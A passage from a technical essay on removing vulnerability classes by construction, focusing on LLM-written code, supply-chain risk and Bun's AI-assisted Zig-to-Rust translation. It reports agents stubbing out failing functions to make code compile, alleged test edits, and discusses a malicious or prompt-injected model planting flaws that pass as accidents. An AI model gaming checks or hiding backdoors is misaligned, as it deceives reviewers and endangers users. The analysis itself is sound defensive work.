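Link previews are harder to secure, since users may link to any public site. The host can supply a fetch function that refuses internal addresses. A type such as `PublicUrl` isn't enough by itself, because whoever controls a domain name can point it at an internal address after the URL has been checked. The fetch function therefore has to check the numeric address it is about to connect to, and repeat the check after every redirect.

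### Cryptographic misuse

Two common encryption methods, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, take a message, a secret key and a nonce, a number that the program must use only once with each key. Both methods turn the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, k, and combine it with the message using exclusive or (⊕). If a program encrypts messages p₁ and p₂ with the same key and nonce, an attacker who intercepts both results can compute

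c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

When two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, combining the ciphertexts cancels out the keystream, so anyone who knows one message can work out the other, as far as the two overlap. In AES-GCM, reusing a nonce also lets an attacker forge messages.

In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for 240 Rust programs that use these methods. Only 56 compiled. Their own analyser found problems in 32 of those (57%), but this figure sounds worse than it is because all 32 called `unwrap()` on cryptographic operations, which stops the program if the operation fails. An attacker might use this to crash a service by sending a malformed message, but not to read anything.

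Two of the 56 programs had critical flaws, which gives a rate of 3.6% with a confidence interval of 1% to 12%. One had its key written in the source code. The other reused a nonce, in simplified form like this:

```rust
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let first = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message)?;
let second = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, payload)?;   // the same nonce again
```

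The library's types check the length of a nonce but not whether the program has used it before. Rust's ownership rules could check that as well, if the library made nonces impossible to copy:

```rust
pub struct FreshNonce([u8; 12]);   // private field, no copying

impl FreshNonce {
    pub fn random() -> FreshNonce { /* ... */ }
}

impl Cipher {
    pub fn encrypt(&self, nonce: FreshNonce, text: &[u8]) -> Vec<u8> { /* ... */ }
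}
```

The first call to `encrypt` takes ownership of the nonce, so a second call with the same one doesn't compile. Two random nonces could still be the same. With 96-bit nonces and 2³² messages under one key, the probability is about 2⁶⁴ / 2⁹⁷, or one in 8.6 billion. A simpler design generates the nonce inside `encrypt` and stores it with the encrypted message, so callers never handle it.

A type could exclude the fixed key by reversing the rule for trusted queries, which must come from the source code. If the only ways to obtain a `Key` are to generate one at random or load one from a key store, a program can't make one from a literal. Neither type stops a developer from picking the wrong tool, for example by encrypting passwords instead of hashing them.

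Among the programs that failed to compile, the most common error, at 41%, was a call to a function that doesn't exist. The Rust compiler stopped all of these. An application in Deng and colleagues' sample had the same error in JavaScript, which reports a missing function only when the line runs. Its error handling hid the failure, and the application went on storing secrets without effective encryption.

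### Leaked credentials

A password or access key is usually an ordinary string, so a program can put it anywhere that accepts strings. In one project that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent followed instructions to hide an OpenAI key in the code with a simple letter-shifting cipher. Another application stored users' access tokens in the browser as base64, a text format that anyone can decode.

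Capabilities can prevent much of this. Cloudflare's bindings keep keys outside the generated program, and TACIT's `Classified` wrapper stops code from printing a secret that it has to handle. But these protections apply only while the program runs. In a third project, the agent exported the database to backup files and expected the user to keep them out of the code repository, but the user published them on GitHub. Deng and colleagues attribute 6.1% of the flaws to security steps that an agent left to the user. No type in the application could have stopped the upload, but the agent could have written the backups outside the project folder.

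### Resource exhaustion

Memory-safe code can still use up a server's time, memory or disk space. Some restricted languages at least guarantee that every program finishes. Cedar, for example, has no loops, so every access decision finishes.

Most applications need loops, so the host has to set an execution budget, such as Wasmtime's fuel. A framework can also limit the size of requests by default. The right limit depends on the application, because a video site has to accept files that a comment form should refuse. A budget for each request doesn't limit the number of requests. Tenzai found that the agents almost never tried to limit login attempts, which leaves attackers free to keep guessing passwords.

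### Sorting the published lists

Whether construction can remove a vulnerability class depends on who can state its safety precondition. A class is removable if a library author can state the precondition once for all programs. It is partly removable if a mechanism can force a check or limit the damage, but someone has to supply the rule for each application. It is not removable if the mistake is in the rule itself, or if the class covers too many different mistakes to have one precondition.

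Applied to the 2025 edition of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses, this rule gives:

| Group | Entries, with CWE numbers |
|---|---|
| Removable (14) | Six kinds of memory error (120, 121, 122, 125, 416, 787), use of a null pointer (476), SQL injection (89), cross-site scripting (79), command injection (77, 78), code injection (94), unsafe deserialization (502), cross-site request forgery (352) |
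| Partly removable (7) | Missing authorization (862), access through a number the user can change (639), missing authentication (306), path traversal (22), dangerous file uploads (434), SSRF (918), resource use without limits (770) |
| Not removable (4) | Incorrect authorization (863), improper access control (284), exposure of sensitive information (200), improper input validation (20) |

In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. A framework can block this by requiring a secret token with every request that changes data. This rule is the same for every site, so the class counts as removable. Tenzai's agents nevertheless left this protection out.

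Some of these decisions are debatable. Kern treats path traversal as a kind of injection, which would make it removable, but a program that holds every customer's files also needs a rule about which files belong to which customer. He also traces most of the 2024 list to common mistakes such as memory errors and injection. The last group is mostly very general entries such as CWE-200, which MITRE classes as a weakness described in very abstract terms, typically independent of any language or technology.

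OWASP's ten categories are less encouraging. Only injection is removable as a whole:

| OWASP category, 2025 | Group | Share of flaws found by Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Removable | 16.8% |
| Broken access control | Partly removable | 28.6% |
| Authentication failures | Partly removable | 14.8% |
| Cryptographic failures | Partly removable | 9.4% |
| Security misconfiguration | Partly removable | 9.1% |
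| Supply chain failures | Partly removable | 6.2% |
| Logging failures | Partly removable | 5.4% |
| Mishandled exceptions | Partly removable | 3.5% |
| Data integrity failures | Partly removable | 1.0% |
| Insecure design | Not removable | 5.2% |

The lists differ mainly because MITRE's covers all software, including programs in C and C++, while OWASP's covers web applications, most of which already use memory-safe languages. If safe libraries had prevented every injection flaw in Deng and colleagues' sample but no others, 987 of the 1,186 flaws would have remained.

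That calculation understates what construction can do, because the partly removable categories contain some fully removable weaknesses. Broken access control covers 40 CWEs, including a missing or insecure cookie setting (CWE-1275) that a framework could prevent with a secure default. Logging failures include log injection, which a logging library can prevent, as well as events that nobody thought to record.

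### Harm without a mistake

A program can be free of every weakness on both lists and still be malware. The lists describe mistakes, and malware that works as its author intended may contain none.

A program that encrypts all the files on a computer and sends the key to a server may be a sensible protection against theft if the computer's owner runs the server, but it is ransomware if a criminal does. Both versions could consist of the same safe Rust, with a fresh nonce for every file. They differ in who receives the key and whether the owner agreed, and a type checker can't check either. Memory safety makes a program more reliable whatever its purpose, and some ransomware, such as BlackCat, which appeared in 2021, is written in Rust.

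A capability-restricted runtime can limit malware without recognising it, but a malicious backup program can still misuse the file and network access that a legitimate one would also need.

### Kern's well-meaning author

Kern describes Safe Coding as a way to help "well-intentioned developers avoid unintentional errors". He doesn't claim that it works where developers may be malicious, as in a cloud service that runs strangers' code.

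His example is the trick mentioned earlier, in which a programmer writes code that rebuilds a user's text by looking up each character in a table of one-character literals and joining the results. The compiler accepts the copy as a trusted query.

The proof by induction described earlier still holds. If L is the set of literals in a program, the type guarantees that every query belongs to L\*, the set of strings formed by joining members of L. This is a strong restriction when the literals are long fragments of SQL. But if L includes every character as its own literal, L\* contains every possible string, and the guarantee excludes nothing.

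The type tracks the origin of each piece but not who chose their sequence. The user's text affects the query indirectly, much as a salary affects whether a program prints "high". A strict noninterference rule would forbid this, but it would also forbid the sortable table, where a user's choice selects one of several constants. The two programs differ in how much control they give the user, which is hard to express in a type. Kern leaves this to developers' judgement.

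### Is a model a well-meaning author?

A model that merely makes mistakes is similar to the developer Kern has in mind. A trusted string type stops it from pasting input into a query, just as it stops a person. But Kern also relies on developers to recognise that some code is unacceptable even if it compiles. A model that keeps getting a type error might build the character table to clear the error. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. But agents do sometimes weaken protections to clear an error, and sometimes write code whose risks they have just acknowledged, so Kern's assumption is probably less reliable for models than for Google's developers.

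A model that has read an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to write safe code, because the attacker can ask for exactly what a well-meaning developer would never write. Its programs need defences designed for a hostile author, as in TACIT, or a runtime that withholds the powers an attacker would want.

The same defences apply to a model that intends harm, because they don't depend on the author's motives. Such a model might plant a flaw that looks like an accident. If the application's types rule out SQL injection, the model can't disguise a backdoor as a careless query, but it could still write a slightly too permissive access rule, which a reviewer would have trouble telling from an honest mistake. Removing vulnerability classes therefore leaves a malicious author fewer kinds of flaw to plant, but the remaining kinds are the ones that tools give reviewers the least help in finding.

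The code itself rarely shows which kind of model wrote it. A team can learn more from what the model read and what the program will be able to access. Kern's assumption may be reasonable for code that a model wrote from the team's own instructions and that people then reviewed, but not for a program that an agent writes and immediately runs after reading customers' emails.

### Dependencies and code that runs during the build

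Most teams use libraries written by people they have never met, and a malicious library can do harm without an escape hatch such as `unsafe`. In most languages, a library shares the ambient authority of the whole program, so even one written entirely in safe Rust can read the user's files and send them elsewhere. The setting that forbids `unsafe` code concerns memory safety and doesn't restrict access to files or networks.

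Some library code runs before the application does. A Rust library can include a build script, which Rust's build tool runs on the developer's machine, and macros that run during compilation. The JavaScript package manager npm can run a package's scripts when it installs the package. Such code normally runs with the developer's permissions, which may give it access to the keys for publishing software. Confining the finished application in WebAssembly can't stop this code, because it has already run.

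In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression library, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in it. Part of the code that inserted the backdoor was in the build files of the release archive but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally look. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer. The library is written in C, but the attack didn't depend on a memory error, and a malicious build script can change a program in any language.

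Agents add to the risk when they choose libraries themselves. A model may name a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish a harmful one under that name. Deng and colleagues' figures don't measure this danger. They attribute supply chain failures mostly to carelessness, such as secrets in public files and unchanged default passwords.

Capabilities can also protect the build. A team can download the libraries first, compare each file with a recorded hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), and then build the application in a sandbox without network access or keys. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but the file could already have been harmful then. The sandbox keeps a build script from stealing keys, but the script may still be able to alter the application being built. The team therefore has to decide which libraries may run code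 during the build. If an agent can add dependencies without approval, the agent makes that decision instead of the team.

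## Can existing code be moved over, and at what cost?

Teams can move existing code to a safer language, and language models have made this much less work. But teams may not need to move most of it, because using the safer language only for new code already removes many vulnerabilities.

### The case for starting with new code

Google's Android team left most of its existing C and C++ in place when it began to favour memory-safe languages. According to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why*, the team relied on a simulation that drew on a study of how long vulnerabilities survive.

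Google (2024) cites research showing that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. This means developers find and fix about the same share of the remaining vulnerabilities each year.

Let N be the number of flaws in a program, a the number that developers add each year, and λ the average number of years a flaw survives. Then

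dN/dt = a − N/λ

Suppose developers add *a* flaws per year, and a flaw lasts an average of λ years before they fix it. If nothing changes, the number of flaws settles at *a*λ, where developers fix flaws as fast as they add them. If they stop adding flaws when the program has N₀, the number left after t years is N₀e^(−t/λ).

Suppose developers add 100 memory flaws a year and the average flaw survives for four years. The program then contains 400 flaws. The table shows what happens if the team switches to a safe language for all its new code, or for enough of it to cut new flaws to 20 a year.

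| Years after the change | Flaws left, with no new ones | Flaws left, with 20 new ones a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 243 | 274 |
| 5 | 115 | 172 |
| 10 | 33 | 106 |

In the last column, the team still writes some unsafe code, so the total amount grows even though flaws fall by almost three quarters. Google calls this counterintuitive.

Android's record shows a similar pattern. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) projected 36 memory flaws for 2024, down from 223 in 2019. If Android had stopped adding such flaws completely in 2019, that fall would imply that they lasted about 2.7 years on average. But Android was still adding C and C++ code, so either flaws lasted less time than that or something else helped, such as better testing of the old code.

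This plan requires old and new code to work together, and Arghire reported in SecurityWeek that Google would focus on this interoperability instead of rewriting everything. Bindings between Rust and C need care, since they contained many of the unsound functions that Momeu and Sen found.

### What if models find old flaws faster?

The formula assumes that λ stays the same, but language models can shorten it by finding flaws faster, as they did in Wasmtime.

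Suppose models cut the average lifetime of a flaw in the example from four years to one. If the program still had 400 flaws, people would start finding them at 400 a year instead of 100. If the team had switched to safe code five years earlier, only 115 flaws would remain, and people would start finding them at 115 a year. Writing new code safely therefore helps even more when flaws are found quickly. Whether the old code becomes safer or more dangerous in the meantime depends on whether defenders or attackers find the flaws first.

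A more serious problem is that a study of lifetimes can include only flaws that somebody has found. The program might also contain 1,000 flaws that older methods could never detect. These would not become rarer with age, and they would be missing from the data until a better tool found them. If AI models can find many such flaws, old code is less safe than Google's model suggests.

Cable (2026), in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, says that nearly all the flaws AI models find belong to familiar classes, such as buffer overflows. This supports using languages that exclude those classes, but he gives no figures for how old the flaws are. Cable, a former CISA adviser who now runs a company that secures AI coding, argues that rewriting a critical library once may be a better investment than spending millions to find and patch its flaws. That seems most likely true of old code that handles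 data from outsiders, where an undiscovered flaw does the most harm.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. Its developers wrote it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how language models translated its 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and most of the figures are his.

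Bun's developers were already fuzzing it around the clock and testing every change with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. They still kept finding use-after-free errors and memory leaks. Sumner had planned to add pointer types that track ownership, but he expected them to be more awkward than Rust's and to guarantee nothing. He tried a full translation instead:

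1. Sumner and the model wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then went through the fields of every data structure and worked out how long the memory behind each one had to last.
2. For each of the 1,448 files, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.
3. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They fixed failing tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

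At one point, the agents made code compile by putting empty stubs in place of functions that had errors. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them, and the problem stopped within hours.

The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. The $165,000 doesn't include his own time or the work after the merge, such as 11 rounds of security review.

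### How the team tested the new version

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux they make about 1.39 million individual checks. Few old C libraries are likely to have tests this thorough, and without them a team would have much less reason to trust a translation.

Sumner says the team did not skip or delete any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the team of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims could be true, and changing a test doesn't always hide a fault. One test checked that deeply nested input caused an error, but the Rust version used less stack space and could read the input.

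The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved a line like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds, including the call to `insert_stale` inside it, whereas the matching Zig assertion runs in every build. Bun needed the `insert_stale` call to update web pages during development, so updates worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in release builds.

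In another regression, a wrong constant in the new code let large projects trigger an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before it could write past the end of an array. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks.

### How much of Bun is still unsafe?

A week after the merge, an AI-generated audit by Bun (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. It estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 of them with safe code but would have to keep about 4,000. In July, Sumner reported roughly 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. Most of the blocks were a single line, either a pointer from C++ or a call to a C library.

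The small share of lines is only partly reassuring, because a mistake in one `unsafe` block can affect safe code elsewhere. The audit also found that some functions marked safe were unsound. Random Chaos, an unsigned news summary, describes a bug report about one such function, which let safe code read a file path after the program had freed the path's memory. The summary is weak evidence by itself, but it describes the kind of fault the audit was meant to find.

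Bun's developers now run part of the code under Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour. Miri can examine only particular runs of a program, and it can't show that code is sound, according to Rust's documentation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet. The stable release came out on 20 August, and *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fixes more than 2,900 issues. That total covers all the work since version 1.3, so it doesn't measure the effect of Rust. A later update, announced on 10 October, fixed another 166 (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*).

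The reduction in memory use is easier to trace to the translation. Building the same project 2,000 times in one process used to take 6,745 MB of memory and now takes 609 MB. Safe Rust doesn't rule out memory leaks, but it runs cleanup code automatically, which Sumner says made the leaks easier to fix with confidence.

In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complained before the release about repeated delays and more than 5,000 open pull requests. The Rust compiler now checks most of the code for errors that Zig allowed, so he went too far in arguing that the number of `unsafe` blocks suggests the rewrite failed to deliver memory safety. But nobody seems to have published vulnerability counts from before and after the move, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

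Kelley (2026) says in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the main problem was the quality of Bun's code. He created Zig, so he has a reason to defend it, but Sumner also says other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs. If the design was partly to blame, a faithful translation would have preserved much of the problem.

### Why translated code stays unsafe

Translating C is harder in one respect, because Zig's slices store their length and C's pointers don't. This C function returns the last number in an array:

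```c
int last(const int *values, int count) {
    return values[count - 1];
}
```

A line-by-line translation into Rust keeps the pointer:

```rust
unsafe fn last(values: *const i32, count: i32) -> i32 {
    *values.offset((count - 1) as isize)
}
```

An experienced Rust developer would write this instead:

```rust
fn last(values: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    values.last().copied()
}
```

The C signature doesn't show whether `count` is the array's real length or whether `values` still points to allocated memory. A translator that works on one function at a time can't check either condition, so it has to rely on the caller to meet them. The safe version requires every caller to pass a slice and to handle an empty array. If a caller received a bare pointer itself, its own signature has to change too.

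The safe version also behaves differently. With a count of zero, the C function reads memory before the start of the array, while the Rust function returns `None`. A translator therefore can't be both completely faithful to C and completely safe.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, started TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in 2024 to automate the harder kind of translation. Its goal is code of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce. Models were far from this in 2025. In CRUST-Bench's original tests, which require safe Rust interfaces, the best model translated only 15 of 100 C projects correctly at the first attempt. Bun's agents used a much newer model and could compile, test and correct their code many times, but they were free to use `unsafe`, so their success doesn't show that models can now turn a large C program into safe Rust.

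### What the safe version costs

Runtime checks don't seem to slow programs much. In Sumner's tests on Linux, web servers handled 2.8% to 4.8% more requests per second after the move to Rust, even though the new version added bounds checks. He attributes the gain to optimisations that work across Rust and C++, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the checks. Kern points out that code can often avoid bounds checks by stepping through a list with an iterator instead of using indexes.

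Most of the work on safe libraries comes at the start, and *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes the upkeep at Google as modest. Once applications share a framework, its maintainers can often protect them against a new attack without any work by the applications' developers.

Developers also have to rewrite valid code that the compiler can't prove safe. Models may reduce this burden, since they can read an error and try again. In TACIT's customer service tests, fewer than 8% of programs needed a retry. But writing a short new program is easier than reorganising an old one, and a design such as a doubly linked list may need much more than a local fix.

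Some code will always contain risky operations. A device driver controls hardware by writing to particular memory addresses, and a compiler can't determine what the hardware will do. Old interfaces cause similar difficulties. Bun, for example, still depends on Safari's JavaScript engine, which is written in C++, and on several C libraries.

In one case, translated code called a C library to close a connection to another program and then freed the connection's memory. The library finishes closing the connection later, so it would have used the freed memory. The code compiled, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake before the merge.

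### Protecting code that stays in C or C++

A team can get some protection without switching languages. Hardened versions of the C++ standard library add bounds checks to types such as `std::vector`, so an out-of-bounds index stops the program. Developers mostly need to recompile their code with a different setting. Google reported in 2024 that the checks slowed its services by an average of about 0.3%. They don't apply to raw pointers and don't catch use after free.

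CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, provides the protection in hardware by turning each pointer into a capability that includes the bounds of the memory it can access. A hidden tag marks the capability as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to alter the pointer's bytes directly. If a program copies 150 bytes into a 100-byte title, as in the earlier example, the processor stops it at the 101st byte.

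CHERI requires new processors, and its pointers, called capabilities, take twice as much memory. Much existing C code needs few changes, but programs that store pointers as ordinary integers may need more. To prevent use-after-free errors, the system has to find and revoke old capabilities before it reuses the memory they point to.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
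| Hardened C++ library | Bad indexes in standard containers | Errors through bare pointers, most use after free, data races |
| CHERI | Access outside an object, forged pointers | Use after free unless the system cancels old pointers, and some overflows between fields of one object |
| Old C library inside WebAssembly | Damage to memory outside the library | Corruption of the library's own data |

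### What governments ask for

The amount of old code makes a complete rewrite unrealistic in the short term. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the FBI and CISA found in 2024 that more than half of critical open-source projects were in memory-unsafe languages.

US agencies have asked companies to plan a gradual move to memory-safe languages. In January 2025, CISA and the FBI advised companies that make software for critical infrastructure not to start new products in a memory-unsafe language if a safe alternative is readily available. For existing products, they asked companies to publish a plan by the start of 2026 that prioritises code that faces the network or handles cryptography. In June 2025, CISA and the National Security Agency also favoured gradual adoption, beginning with new code.

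All of this guidance is voluntary. The request for a plan also exempts products whose makers have announced that support will end before 2030.
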